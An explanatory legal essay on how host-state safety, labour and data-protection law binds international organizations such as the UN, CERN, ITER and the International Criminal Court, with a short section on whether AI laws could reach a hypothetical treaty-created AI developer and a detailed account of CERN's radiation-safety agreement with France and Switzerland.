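# Host-state safety, environmental, labour and data-protection law inside international organizations, and whether AI laws could bind a treaty-created developer

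## International organizations and the law of the state they sit in

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and that has a legal existence separate from theirs. Examples include the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the European Patent Organisation. These organizations have no territory, so each works on land inside a host state, whose laws on building safety, waste, working hours and personal data bind everybody else there. Treaties mostly determine how far those laws also govern the organization and what the host state can do when the organization breaks them. These treaties differ a good deal between organizations.

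The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, has tried to define the term "international organization". Under the definition presented to it in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Paparinskis, 2023), an international organization is established by a treaty or another instrument of international law and has its own international legal personality, so it can hold rights and duties under international law in its own name. Its members may include other entities besides states, and at least one of its organs can express a will distinct from that of the members. The drafters argued over this last element, which some thought superfluous once an organization has legal personality. In practice, the organ is usually a council or assembly whose decisions count as the organization's own. Private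 persons and non-governmental organizations cannot found such a body, so neither a charity with offices in eighty countries nor a multinational company is an international organization.

### The founding treaty and the headquarters agreement

An international organization's founding treaty sets out its purpose, its membership and how its members make decisions. The organization and its host state normally fix its legal status on the host's territory in a second treaty, the headquarters agreement. In its advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards UN bodies in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice repeated that states have "a sovereign power of decision" over whether to accept a headquarters or regional office (United Nations, 2025). Because a state can refuse to host an organization, its bargaining power is greatest before it signs the headquarters agreement.

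CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators on a site that straddles the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Its founding convention dates from 1953 and entered into force in September 1954, according to the treaty preamble on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2007). CERN concluded an agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and one with France in 1965, when the two states agreed to extend the site onto French territory.

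Those two agreements cover only the host states. As CERN's work spread into other countries, its members adopted a protocol on privileges and immunities. According to the CERN Courier (2004), this brought CERN into line with bodies such as the European Space Agency that already had international status in all their member states.

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a party to the ITER treaty, but France, the host state, is not. The ITER Organization and the French government therefore signed a separate headquarters agreement in November 2007, which took effect in April 2008 after the French parliament approved it.

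### Immunity, inviolability and internal rules

Immunity from jurisdiction bars national courts and authorities from proceeding against an international organization. CERN has this immunity in Switzerland under Article 6 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955), the Swiss headquarters agreement. The immunity covers every form of legal action unless CERN's governing Council, or someone acting for it, has formally waived it. Public authorities also may not search, requisition, confiscate or otherwise interfere with CERN's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it.

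Lawyers distinguish between immunity from jurisdiction, which stops a court from hearing a case, and immunity from execution, which stops anyone from seizing assets to satisfy a judgment. An organization can waive the first and keep the second. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which has 162 states parties, a waiver of immunity never extends to execution.

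Inviolability bars host-state officials from entering an organization's premises or seizing documents without its consent. Under Article 3 of the Swiss agreement, Swiss officials may enter CERN's land or buildings only with the express agreement of the Director-General or an authorised representative. Article 4 protects CERN's archives and all documents in its possession. What counts as premises can be disputed. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the Court held that a school or clinic counts as UN premises if its services form part of the mandate of the UN agency that runs it. It also held that the UN's own view of whether a facility remains its premises is presumed correct, and that states may set this presumption aside only for the most compelling reasons. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though the American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes them as authoritative interpretations.

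An organization that local courts cannot reach makes many of its own rules, which are binding within the organization. CERN, for example, has staff rules and regulations, pension fund rules, financial rules, safety rules and the Director-General's administrative circulars. Internal rules matter in everyday practice because organizations' most frequent disputes with private parties are with staff, and internal staff rules usually govern those disputes.

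### Why states grant immunity

States have immunity in one another's courts because they are sovereign equals. An organization has no sovereignty and is given immunity so that it can carry out the task its members gave it. The Court drew this distinction in 2025 and referred to the drafters of the UN Charter, who in 1945 wanted to stop any single member from obstructing the UN's work or adding to its burdens.

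UN lawyers made the argument more concrete in 1980, in a brief to a US appeals court hearing a suit against the Organization of American States. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), a study for the International Law Commission, quotes the brief at length. It argued that a founding treaty defines how much influence each member has and how the member may use it, generally through the organization's collective organs. The host state has a place in those organs like any other member, but its courts can also reach the organization's offices, officials and bank accounts because they happen to be on its territory. If the host state could use those courts against the organization, it would shift the balance of power that the members had agreed on. On this account, immunity is a pledge among the members that none will take "an undue share of influence". The same reasoning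 extends to inspectors, since an inspectorate that can close a building could delay a programme that the host government had failed to vote down.

The argument that immunity protects an organization's independence is a good one, but it supports a narrower immunity than the blanket one in many treaties, because a suit over an unpaid invoice gives the host state very little leverage over policy. Reinisch accepts that national courts may be well suited to ordinary contract and injury claims, and points out that organizations sometimes waive immunity or go to national courts themselves, evidently without losing their independence. He still recommends respecting immunity as a matter of principle, provided that claimants have somewhere else to go. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), where it said that immunity can impair the right of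 access to a court unless the claimant has reasonable alternative means.

The Commission's draft guidelines reflect that bargain. It adopted them on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026) described how the drafters argued over whether states "should" or "shall" respect immunity and settled on "is to be respected". They also deleted the word "jurisdictional", so the guideline also covers immunity from enforcement. A companion guideline calls on organizations to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes. The guidelines are recommendations, but many organizations have already promised this by treaty, as CERN did in Article 24 of its agreement with Switzerland. Contract disputes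 usually go to arbitration. Organizations generally considered it the only appropriate method for disputes with private contractors, according to the case summary in vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who work at international organizations sometimes say that national law does not apply there. Roy (2007), of the safety unit in CERN's accelerator department, wrote on a slide, "National laws are not applicable". In the same slides, Roy describes French nuclear safety experts examining CERN's safety documents for more than two years and making regular visits afterwards. These statements can both be fair because whether host-state law applies to conduct inside the organization is a separate question from whether a host-state authority may enter and inspect, and from whether anyone can compel the organization to comply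 or punish it if it has not.

A hypothetical organization has a tower crane on its site. Host-state regulations require a load test every twelve months, but nobody has tested the crane for three years, and one of its cables is fraying.

Whether the twelve-month rule binds the organization depends on the headquarters agreement, whose clauses vary, and on whether the organization has the power to replace the rule with its own. If nothing displaces the rule, it applies and the organization is in breach, even if immunity prevents a court from hearing the case. Reinisch likewise calls the choice of applicable law "analytically distinct" from the means of settling a dispute. In injury claims, the law of the place where the harm occurred usually governs, even if no local judge will ever hear the case. UN practice is consistent with this. In 1986 the General Assembly capped damages for acts within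 the UN's headquarters district in New York, departing from local law as the headquarters agreement allowed. The cap would have had little point if local law did not apply inside the district.

An international organization's site remains part of the country around it. A French Senate document on CERN describes the general principle of a 1965 convention between France and Switzerland, under which each state's authorities have authority over their own part of the site, with police action as the main exception. The convention divides authority between the two states but does not remove CERN's immunity from either.

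A labour inspector may have no right to enter an international organization's premises even when the regulation she enforces applies there. Under a clause like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland, she needs the Director-General's express consent. An organization and its host state can settle inspection rights in advance, as the ITER Organization and France did. The ITER headquarters agreement allows additional protocols on inspection despite the site's inviolability, and the French parliament approved one on labour inspection in April 2010.

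If the Director-General lets the inspector in and she orders the crane out of service, the organization might still carry on using it. The law applies, but inspection depends on consent, and without a waiver no prosecutor can take the organization to court and no bailiff can impound the crane. A rigger injured by the cable would have to bring any claim against the organization before whatever arbitrator or tribunal it has provided. The answers are different if a local firm owns and operates the crane, because the firm does not have the organization's immunity.

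The host state still has the remedies of a treaty partner. Under its agreement with Switzerland, CERN must cooperate with the authorities to ensure that police regulations are observed. Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to a three-member tribunal. Switzerland may take precautions for its own security, and if talks on revising the agreement fail, it can end the agreement on two years' notice. These remedies are slow and heavy-handed for a minor safety fault such as a frayed cable, but they do give a Director-General a reason to fix it.

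An international organization can also write its own rules and still admit inspectors from its host states. Under the draft radiation agreement with France and Switzerland that CERN (2010) put before its Council, CERN writes the rules. The two states' authorities check that those rules give guarantees equivalent to national law, and they visit the site on dates that all three parties agree on.

The UN's 1946 convention forbids interference with UN property by "legislative action" as well as by courts and officials, so in some cases a law could itself violate the convention. A general regulation on cranes seems unlikely to count as interference, but a statute that singled out the UN's equipment might.

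### An AI developer created by treaty

Proposals for joint international AI projects raise the possibility of an international organization, created by treaty, that trains advanced AI models. Such a developer is hypothetical, but the three questions would arise for it much as they do at CERN. It would employ people and need data centres, which require electricity, cooling and building permits. Its training data would probably contain personal information.

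AI laws would add rules about the product itself. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places duties on those who develop AI models and put them on the market. A treaty-created developer would raise the questions of whether these duties apply to a body that is neither a company nor part of any one state's government, whether a regulator could examine a model on the organization's own servers, and whether anyone could fine the organization or make it withdraw the model.

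Veber (2024), in *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid*, answers the first and last of these differently for the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. EU rules on data protection and AI seem, by their own terms, to apply in part to humanitarian organizations. But Veber argues that immunity prevents their enforcement, so the agency's internal rules are the main law governing its use of AI.

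That conclusion may not carry over to a new developer. The World Food Programme belongs to the UN system and is backed by a widely ratified convention, while a new organization would start with no such backing. Veber derives immunity from general international law, which would help a new organization, but that basis is uncertain. According to Fife, the Commission's drafters left the status of immunity under customary law, "if any", to their commentary. It is safer to assume only that the developer would have the immunities granted by its own treaties, in the states that had joined them.

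The limits of those treaties would matter more for a model than for a crane, because a trained model consists largely of its weights, the numerical values that training produces, and staff can copy these to a rented server in another country. Wording like that of CERN's Swiss agreement, which protects property wherever it is and whoever holds it, could cover a copy in a commercial data centre, but only where the state concerned had accepted that wording. A state outside the treaty might have no obligations to the organization, and its regulators could treat the copy like a company's files.

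## How to find out which law governs an organization's site

Whether host-state law applies to a crane at CERN or to the servers of a treaty-created developer depends mainly on what the states agreed in writing. They rarely put it all in one document, so there are usually five kinds to check, and it helps to go from the most general to the most specific.

### Five documents to read

The founding treaty is the first text to check because it sometimes settles the question by itself, as ITER's does for nuclear safety. More often it promises immunity in general terms and refers to another text. The European Patent Organisation, which grants patents for about forty European states, is an example. Article 8 of its founding convention, in the European Patent Office's *Chapter II*, leaves the conditions of immunity to an annexed protocol.

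The second document is that protocol on privileges and immunities, which generally applies in every member state. The UN's equivalent is its 1946 convention. People usually consult these texts for immunity from jurisdiction, but they should also look for exemptions from regulation, which, unlike immunity, change the law that applies. The exemption in the UN convention is narrow and lets the UN hold funds, gold and currency free of financial controls. The one in the International Criminal Court's (2007) agreement with the Netherlands is much wider. It frees all the court's property from "restrictions, regulations, control or moratoria of any nature", to the extent that the court's functions require this.

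In some countries a treaty has no effect in the courts until national legislation gives it one. The Irish Statute Book contains the government order that gave the patent protocol effect in Ireland, with the protocol's text in a schedule.

The third document to read is the headquarters agreement. Any clause on local law is most likely to be there, often under a heading such as "law and authority". Although it is read third, the agreement can still prevail over other documents. For example, the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States prevails over the 1946 convention if the two are in absolute conflict.

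Special agreements come fourth. Some set up supervision in one field, like CERN's radiation agreement with France and Switzerland, and others change the site's boundaries. The UN's New York agreement covers a "headquarters district" marked out by named streets, and a later agreement between the UN and the United States added an office building at First Avenue and 45th Street. The UN can replace local law only inside the district. If it rented a floor across the road without an agreement adding that floor to the district, the 1946 convention would still make the premises inviolable, but the UN could not replace New York's rules there with its own regulations.

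Internal rules come last because their effect on local law depends on the other four. A safety code can bind all staff, but it displaces the host state's law only if a treaty or general rule of international law gives the organization that power.

### Local law, unless the organization replaces it

Section 7 of the 1947 headquarters agreement between the United Nations and the United States places the New York site under the UN's control and authority. It also applies federal, state and local law there, except where the agreement or the 1946 convention provides otherwise. American courts keep jurisdiction over events on the site, subject to the same exceptions. If one visitor injures another in the lobby, a New York court can hear the case, but it must take the UN's regulations into account.

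Section 8 allows the UN to make regulations for the district that create the conditions "necessary for the full execution of its functions". American law does not apply there to the extent that it conflicts with such a regulation. If the United States thinks the UN has overstepped, three arbitrators decide. Until they do, the UN's regulation applies and the American law does not, to the extent that the UN claims a conflict.

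Fire protection is the one field in which the UN cannot do this, because section 8 does not prevent the "reasonable application" of American fire protection regulations. The UN therefore could not write itself a laxer fire code and claim that New York's no longer applied, although the two sides could argue over what is reasonable in an old building. The UN can expel people who break its regulations, but only American legislation can provide for other penalties or detention.

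The United Nations' *Regulations to Give Effect to Article III, Section 8* (1951), a report by the Secretary-General, describes the first uses of this power. Under a procedure the General Assembly set in December 1950, the Secretary-General was to draft regulations for the Assembly's approval, but could put an urgent one into force at once and report it afterwards. Headquarters Regulation No. 1 took effect that way on 26 February 1951. It made the UN's own social security scheme the only source of claims against the UN for the risks the scheme covered. The Secretary-General feared that without the regulation the UN might have to pay twice for the same injury, once under its own scheme and again under New York's workers' compensation law.

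Draft Regulation No. 2 dealt with professional licences. Doctors, nurses and members of some other occupations needed a New York licence to work at headquarters. Getting one could require local residence, an examination in English and, in many cases, American citizenship or a declaration of intent to acquire it, which was a problem for an organization that is supposed to recruit worldwide. The draft let the Secretary-General set the qualifications instead, provided that doctors and nurses were qualified in their own or another country. Draft No. 3 let him set the opening hours of shops and services, because New York law required some of them to close on election day. The Secretary-General expected to keep local rules whose purpose made sense inside the district. The UN has rarely used its power to make such regulations, and the cap on damages that the Assembly adopted in 1986 was only No.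 4 in the series.

The Netherlands and the International Criminal Court adopted a similar clause sixty years after the UN's. Under Article 8 of their agreement, Dutch law applies on the Court's premises except as the agreement otherwise provides. The Court may make the rules that its functions require, but it must promptly tell the Dutch authorities when it does. Dutch law that conflicts with those rules is not "enforceable" on the premises, whereas American law that conflicts with the UN's rules is not "applicable" at the UN. The different word probably changes very little. Read literally, it would leave the Dutch rule binding on the Court, though nobody could enforce it. But the same article makes the Dutch rule "inapplicable" while a dispute over the conflict is pending, and it would be strange if the rule came back into force once the Court had won.

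The two agreements also treat fire differently. The UN agreement preserves American fire codes. The Dutch one has no equivalent provision, so the Court has more room to write its own fire code. However, unlike the UN agreement, the Dutch agreement presumes consent to any necessary entry if there is a fire and firefighters cannot reach the Court's Registrar or the Registrar's delegate in time.

### Smoking at UN headquarters

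In 2000 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that included rules on smoking at UN headquarters. New York State and New York City then passed laws against smoking in indoor public places, which took effect in 2003. Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a bulletin banning smoking throughout the buildings, and delegates who wanted to keep smoking in the lounge objected. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 14th meeting* (2005) covers the argument that followed in the Assembly's budget committee on 3 November 2003.

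Neither the 1946 convention nor the headquarters agreement has a special rule on smoking, so New York's ban applied under section 7. Bruce Rashkow, who directed the UN's General Legal Division, told the committee that local laws apply to the district as soon as they are passed, without the host country having to ask. The remaining question was whether the UN had displaced the ban under section 8.

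Vasily Gruzdev, the Russian delegate, thought that the Assembly's resolution already laid down where people could smoke, that the New York laws contradicted it, and that section 8 made the resolution prevail. Rashkow replied that the order in which the rules were made did not matter, because only a regulation under section 8 could displace local law, and the resolution was not one. If the Assembly wanted to keep smoking legal at headquarters, it could adopt such a regulation.

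Rashkow had the better argument. By 2003 the Assembly had followed its own procedure for headquarters regulations for half a century. The regulations were numbered, and the early ones began by declaring that they established the conditions necessary for the UN's functions. A resolution passed before there was any local ban to displace is hard to fit into that series. Gruzdev could have answered that section 8 prescribes no particular form and that the Assembly may depart from a procedure it chose for itself. Even so, a regulation has to be necessary for the UN's work, and it would be hard to show that smoking is.

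According to IPS's *UN Reiterates its 18-Year-Old Ban on Smoking* (2026), the Assembly instead adopted a complete ban on indoor smoking at headquarters in November 2008. The ban has not worked perfectly, and the United Nations (2026) sent another reminder in August 2026. But UN policy and New York law now agree, so nobody needs to decide which prevails.

In the 2003 debate, Jaideep Mazumdar, the Indian delegate, pointed out that the headquarters broke many local building rules and asked whether the city could close it. According to the United Nations press account, Rashkow answered that local laws applied but that the UN still had its immunity and inviolability, so its work could continue. A city official told The Washington Times (2003) that the laws were "applicable, but unenforceable."

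The newspaper also reported that the Secretariat Building lacked sprinklers and contained a great deal of asbestos, and that city inspectors had never visited it. The missing sprinklers were a harder problem for the UN than the smoking, because the Assembly could have tried to legalise smoking by regulation but could not have removed a reasonable fire rule that way. City officials still needed the Secretary-General's consent to enter. The agreement provides for passes for city and state employees who inspect or repair utilities, water mains and sewers, but has no equivalent provision for building inspectors. If the UN had refused to address the sprinklers, the United States could have taken it to arbitration.

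### A duty to cooperate with the authorities

The European Patent Organisation's protocol has a different kind of clause, Article 20, which requires the organization to cooperate at all times with the competent authorities of its member states. This cooperation is meant to facilitate the proper administration of justice, prevent abuse of the organization's privileges, and ensure the observance of police regulations and of rules on public health, labour inspection "or other similar national legislation". The organization and a member state may settle the procedure in a complementary agreement, so anyone applying Article 20 should check whether one exists.

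CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland also requires cooperation over police regulations. Article 20 of the patent office's protocol adds public health and labour inspection, which makes it harder for the office to tell a labour inspectorate that it has no role in working conditions there. If the inspectorate wrote to the office's president about excessive working hours, ignoring the letter would be difficult to reconcile with a duty to cooperate "at all times". But Article 20 does not give inspectors a right to enter the premises. Article 1 makes the premises inviolable, and the authorities need the president's consent to enter except in an emergency such as a fire.

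It is less clear whether Article 20 makes the organization itself subject to national labour and health rules, because it contains no sentence like the one in section 7 of the UN agreement. Its wording fits a reading that includes the organization better than one that covers only other people on the site, such as caterers and building contractors, whom the organization must not shelter from the law. Labour inspection mainly concerns employers, and the patent office is the largest employer on its site. A duty to ensure the observance of such rules would also be odd if none of them could ever apply to the organization. This is still an inference, and it does not establish which rules apply or whether a court could enforce them.

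### A promise to obey the host state's law

A submission clause leaves less to infer because the organization promises to observe host-state law in named fields. Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty (2006), for example, requires the organization to follow French rules on safety, licensing and environmental protection, among other fields. Under Article 12, its privileges and immunities do not reduce this duty, which rules out the argument that an immune organization has no real obligation to comply.

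A clause that subjects an organization to host-state law does not by itself waive the organization's immunity. At ITER, the Council, on which the members sit, decides whether to waive it. The treaty requires a waiver when immunity would impede the course of justice and lifting it would not harm the purposes for which the members granted it. The Council also decides whether a waiver would be contrary to the interests of the organization and its members. A French rule can therefore bind ITER even when immunity prevents French courts from hearing a case about it.

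The governing law is harder to determine for fields missing from the list, such as data protection in ITER's case. One could argue that the members deliberately limited French law to the listed fields. Or they may have made an extra promise about the most dangerous activities and left everything else under whatever rules ordinarily apply. The text of Article 14 does not settle this, so a drafter who wants a particular answer should write it into the agreement.

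### Facilities without an international organization

Some international laboratories that governments set up under a treaty are not international organizations. For example, several states signed a convention to build European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility near Hamburg, but gave the job to a GmbH, an ordinary German limited liability company. German law applies to that company much as it does to other companies, so there is no need to look for a clause in a headquarters agreement that makes it apply.

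The European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Lund, Sweden, is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a type of legal entity created by an EU regulation in 2009. An ERIC is governed first by EU law, then by the law of the state where it has its seat for matters EU law doesn't cover. Its own statutes operate within that framework. An ERIC counts as an international organization for certain tax and procurement rules, but it does not have the general immunity from jurisdiction that CERN has, and Swedish regulators can supervise the Lund facility without first negotiating access.

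To find out which law governs such a facility, a reader can check the company's articles or the consortium's statutes, along with the national or EU law under which it was founded. States that want to build something together can choose this form, giving up some independence from the host state but avoiding most of the uncertainty about which law applies.

### When the treaty has no clause on local law

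Many agreements have no general clause on whether local law applies, and lawyers disagree about whether it does in those cases. Some say that host-state law applies throughout the host's territory, including the organization's site, and that immunity only prevents authorities from enforcing it. Others say that the organization's own rules are the only law for its activities unless it accepts national law.

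The second view has practical consequences for safety staff. Roy, the CERN safety officer who wrote that national laws were not applicable, also warned that an intergovernmental organization should "never waive" its rights, for instance by agreeing to abide by a national licensing scheme. On the first view, the underlying safety law would already apply, so an organization that agreed to such a scheme might give up only some freedom from supervision.

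Finn Seyersted, a Norwegian jurist, developed the best-known argument for the organization's autonomy, most fully in *Common Law of International Organizations* (2008). He held that every international organization has inherent and exclusive jurisdiction over its organs and its officials in their official capacity, whether or not a treaty grants it. Staff disputes support this view, since an organization's administrative tribunal normally decides them under staff rules and general principles, without applying the host state's employment code. The arrangement is also practical, because an organization with offices in thirty countries could hardly run one civil service under thirty employment codes.

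In Seyersted's theory, an organization has inherent jurisdiction only over its own organs and officials. It needs some further legal basis for authority over territory or over people outside the organization. The theory therefore strongly supports an organization that applies its own rules on promotion and pensions, but gives much weaker support to one that claims no building code applies to a wall beside a public road.

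C. Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer at the International Labour Organization, had earlier approached the question by choosing the right law for each relationship. In *The Proper Law of International Organisations* (1962), he placed an organization's internal affairs under its own law but accepted that national law could govern many of its dealings with outsiders. This seems the more useful starting point because a single site involves many relationships. For example, different laws may govern a laboratory's pension fund and its contract with a cleaning firm.

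Supporters of the first view can cite the UN and International Criminal Court agreements, in which local law is the default. Some national legislation also supports them. Section 88 of the Dutch act on cooperation with the Court, which appears in the University of Nottingham's *Obligations of host State*, excludes Dutch law from detention that the Court orders on its premises. The Dutch parliament would have had little reason to exclude Dutch law if it did not otherwise apply there.

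This evidence is helpful but not decisive. Legislators often write down exclusions just to remove doubt. If local law always applied by default, the UN and the United States might not have needed section 7 to establish it. A clause in one treaty also does not automatically apply under another whose parties left it out. The International Law Commission's 2026 draft guidelines do not resolve the disagreement either, because they concern dispute settlement. However, the distinction Reinisch drew for the Commission between applicable law and dispute settlement fits the first view.

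If a treaty has no clause on which law applies, the most defensible position is that local law covers the physical safety of the site and effects on outsiders, while the organization's own law covers its institutions and its relations with staff. Workplace safety is the hardest case because it belongs to both categories. A rule about crane cables protects the organization's employees, whom Seyersted would leave to internal rules, but it also protects a delivery driver standing under the crane. If the organization has its own crane rules and they are at least as strict as local law, it makes little practical difference which apply. If it has none, it would be hard to justify leaving the site without any crane law.

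### Signs of a misreading

Immunity does not mean that no law applies, but people commonly assume it does, often using a phrase such as "international territory". A spokesman for New York's mayor used that phrase in 2003 to explain why the smoking ban did not apply to the UN. The Washington Times corrected him, but the same article made a similar mistake by describing embassies as sovereign foreign territory where American laws do not apply. An embassy stands on the host state's territory, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires diplomats to respect the host state's laws even though they have immunity.

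People can also go wrong by assuming that the higher-ranking body's rule prevails. During the smoking debate, the Venezuelan delegate was astonished that a host state's law could prevail over a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly outranks New York City Council diplomatically, but under section 8 of the headquarters agreement, the city's law applies until the UN makes a valid regulation to the contrary.

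Practice can mislead about which law applies. Inspectors had never visited the Secretariat Building, but this did not show that the building code was inapplicable, since they could not enter without consent. Compliance does not show that a law is binding either, because an organization may copy a good rule that does not bind it. Roy, for example, described CERN's safety rules as inspired by European directives and national laws.

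## Radiation safety at CERN: internal rules recognised by France and Switzerland

CERN's accelerators produce ionising radiation when their beams strike matter. Some of it passes through the shielding as stray radiation, which stops when the beam does. The beams also make nearby equipment radioactive, and that equipment keeps emitting radiation after the machine shuts down. CERN therefore has to protect its technicians and neighbours and dispose of radioactive waste. National nuclear law governs these matters at comparable French laboratories, but CERN instead applies its own internal rules, which the French and Swiss authorities check for equivalence.

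CERN, France and Switzerland set up this system in a treaty they signed in 2010. The treaty replaced CERN's separate agreements with each state, which had become hard to apply to a single machine.

### Two regimes for one machine

CERN and France signed a convention on radiation protection in 1972 and another in 1984 on the safety of LEP, CERN's large collider at the time. A further convention in July 2000 covered the SPS, an older accelerator; the dismantling of LEP; and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building in LEP's tunnel. Switzerland made its own radiation protection agreement with CERN in 1993.

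*Operations at CERN under INB Regulations*, by Faugier, describes how the French conventions put the accelerators on the same footing as an *installation nucléaire de base*, the French legal category for reactors and other major nuclear facilities. CERN had to divide the whole perimeter into nuclear and conventional zones, and it could not later turn a nuclear zone into a conventional one. Waste from a nuclear zone counted as radioactive or possibly radioactive. CERN also had to trace every piece of equipment that entered or left the perimeter throughout its life. Faugier estimated the staff effort at about nine and a half full-time posts.

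About 70 per cent of the two largest accelerators lay in France. On the Swiss side, the Federal Office of Public Health was in charge, and the French scheme did not extend to CERN's other accelerators there. The same activity could therefore come under different rules on each side of the border, as CERN's *Radiation protection and radiation safety* explained shortly before the 2010 signing. For example, a pump carried from a Swiss workshop into the French-regulated perimeter had to be traced from then on.

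People at CERN disagreed about how the conventions had affected its legal status. Faugier wrote that CERN had agreed to have some of its facilities classified as French nuclear installations and to follow the regulations for them. Roy insisted in 2007 that CERN was not such an installation and dealt with France as an equal partner, but conceded that the wording of the 2000 convention contradicted this. The two accounts are compatible if CERN had promised by treaty to follow rules that would not otherwise have bound it.

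The French review was thorough. For the LHC, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, asked its technical adviser, IRSN, to analyse CERN's safety documents, which included an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The questions and answers filled about 300 pages of faxes. IRSN then presented its conclusions to ASN at a meeting where CERN could contest them. IRSN made no formal recommendations, which according to Roy had never happened before. Roy wondered whether CERN had conceded too much too easily, but thought it was good to agree on safety.

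The old system was a problem because it split the site in two. In September 2010, CERN told its Council that its facilities were technically a single entity and needed a single set of rules. By then, CERN had negotiated a draft agreement with ASN and the Swiss office, France had submitted it to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty, and the Commission had accepted it. The three parties signed on 15 November 2010. According to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN’s facilities*, the agreement took effect on 16 September 2011. It ended the conventions of 1972 and 2000 and the Swiss agreement of 1993.

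### How a CERN rule gains recognition

Article 4 of the agreement (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2011) requires CERN to make rules that guarantee radiation protection and safety at its facilities, from design to dismantling. CERN adopts these rules itself because of its international status, then presents them to the French and Swiss authorities at a tripartite meeting. The parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call an extra meeting.

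The authorities and their technical advisers examine the documents before the meeting. They decide whether to grant recognition of equivalence, which the agreement calls *homologation*. Article 2(d) defines this as written recognition that CERN's rules provide guarantees equivalent to those that would result from the authorities' own national regulations. The rules do not have to be identical. If French regulations required a locked door and CERN instead used a switch that cut the beam whenever someone opened the door, the authorities could recognise CERN's rule as long as it protected people equally well. Each authority compares CERN's rules with its own country's regulations, so on any given point CERN should have to match whichever regulations are stricter.

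Under Article 2(d), the authorities must also take account of CERN's operating needs and the protection of its interests. CERN could cite this requirement to argue for a lower standard. The more natural reading is that its needs can affect the methods it uses to protect people but not the level of protection, since a rule that gave weaker protection would not be equivalent. Still, the requirement gives CERN a bargaining point that an ordinary French laboratory lacks.

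When national law changes significantly after the authorities have recognised a rule, they must tell CERN. CERN must submit any substantial amendment of its own rules for recognition. *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection* (Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, 2016) describes how CERN was adapting its rules to a new Euratom directive and to a planned Swiss ordinance that would reset the levels below which material no longer counts as radioactive. The level was to fall from 1 becquerel per gram to 0.1 for cobalt-60 and from 10 to 0.1 for manganese-54, and to rise from 30 to 1,000 for iron-55. CERN carried out about 11,000 radiation checks a year while its beams were running and about 20,000 during a long shutdown, so it needed instruments and software that could apply the new levels quickly. The agreement sets no deadline for such updates, so CERN's rules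 could lag behind national law for some time without clearly breaching the agreement.

CERN's *Environment Report 2023–2024* states that, as a general practice, French or Swiss law applies, depending on the territory, wherever CERN has no specific regulation. This is compatible with the statement by ASNR, formed in 2025 by the merger of ASN and IRSN, that CERN is "not directly subject to Swiss or French regulations". CERN has its own radiation rules, and national law serves mainly as the standard for judging them.

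Besides recognising CERN's rules, the authorities approve the methods it uses to estimate radiation doses to workers and the public. They also accredit its dosimetry service, which reads the personal dosimeters worn on the site and sends the results to both states for their national registers. CERN acts as secretary to the tripartite meetings and drafts the minutes, which become the record of the meeting's decisions only after the other parties approve them.

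The agreement has no provision on what happens if the authorities refuse to recognise a rule, and it does not expressly forbid CERN to apply the rule anyway. France or Switzerland could reply that CERN must make its rules "in accordance with the procedures defined in this Agreement" (CERN's English draft) and must carry out the agreement in good faith. Their argument seems stronger, because submitting a rule for recognition would have little purpose if CERN could ignore the answer. But an arbitrator would have to settle the point.

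### From the design of a facility to its dismantling

Under Annex 2, when CERN designs a new facility, it sends the authorities an impact study and a preliminary safety file. Before start-up it sends a full safety file and the operating rules. The authorities make observations and requests, and CERN answers them. Once the facility is running, CERN produces a final safety file and updates the operating rules, the waste study, the emergency plan and the annual safety report for the whole site.

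CERN must send a revised safety file before starting any later change that significantly affects safety. Before dismantling the facility, it must submit another impact study and safety file, along with rules for monitoring and maintenance until the work is finished. These stages resemble those Roy described under the French convention, where the safety report went from "as designed" to "as built" to "as operated". The 2010 agreement extended this approach to CERN's whole site, and the Swiss authority now takes part as an equal. New Swiss planning rules will not change this arrangement, because SEFRI's *Ordonnance concernant la procédure d’approbation des plans des constructions et installations* (2025) leaves radiation to the recognition procedure.

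The Ganil accelerator in Caen shows what the same step involves under ordinary French law. Ganil's plan to add a building called Désir to receive its beams required the government to amend the decree that had authorised the accelerator. ASN gave a favourable opinion on the amendment in December 2024. According to ASNR's *Les installations nucléaires de recherche et industrielles diverses* (2026), the regulator expected a separate application in 2026 to put the new equipment into service. At CERN, the authorities would review similar safety documents for a new beam hall, but CERN would not need a French decree or a nuclear operating licence.

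IRSN (2024) explains that CERN falls outside the French nuclear category because of its international status. ASNR instead attributes CERN's special treatment to its "extraterritorial" nature, which is misleading because the site is French and Swiss territory.

### Permits, waste and transport

A small radioactive source of the kind CERN uses to calibrate detectors comes under several sets of rules as it moves. To import it, CERN needs a permit from the French or Swiss authority, issued under that country's law. Each authority takes the other's permits into account, so CERN should not have to justify the import twice. The permit is the closest the authorities come to licensing anything at CERN, and it also sets conditions on how CERN keeps and handles the source, depending on the risk of radioactive material spreading.

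Once the source is on the site, CERN alone decides where to move it, and journeys within CERN's own land need no outside approval. CERN must keep an inventory of its sealed sources and their locations, and it sends the two states a summary every year. If the source travels to another CERN site by public road, European rules on dangerous goods apply, subject to any exemptions the authorities grant under those rules. CERN and the authorities developed a special classification method for such journeys because much of CERN's radioactive material is not in the standard forms that industry ships.

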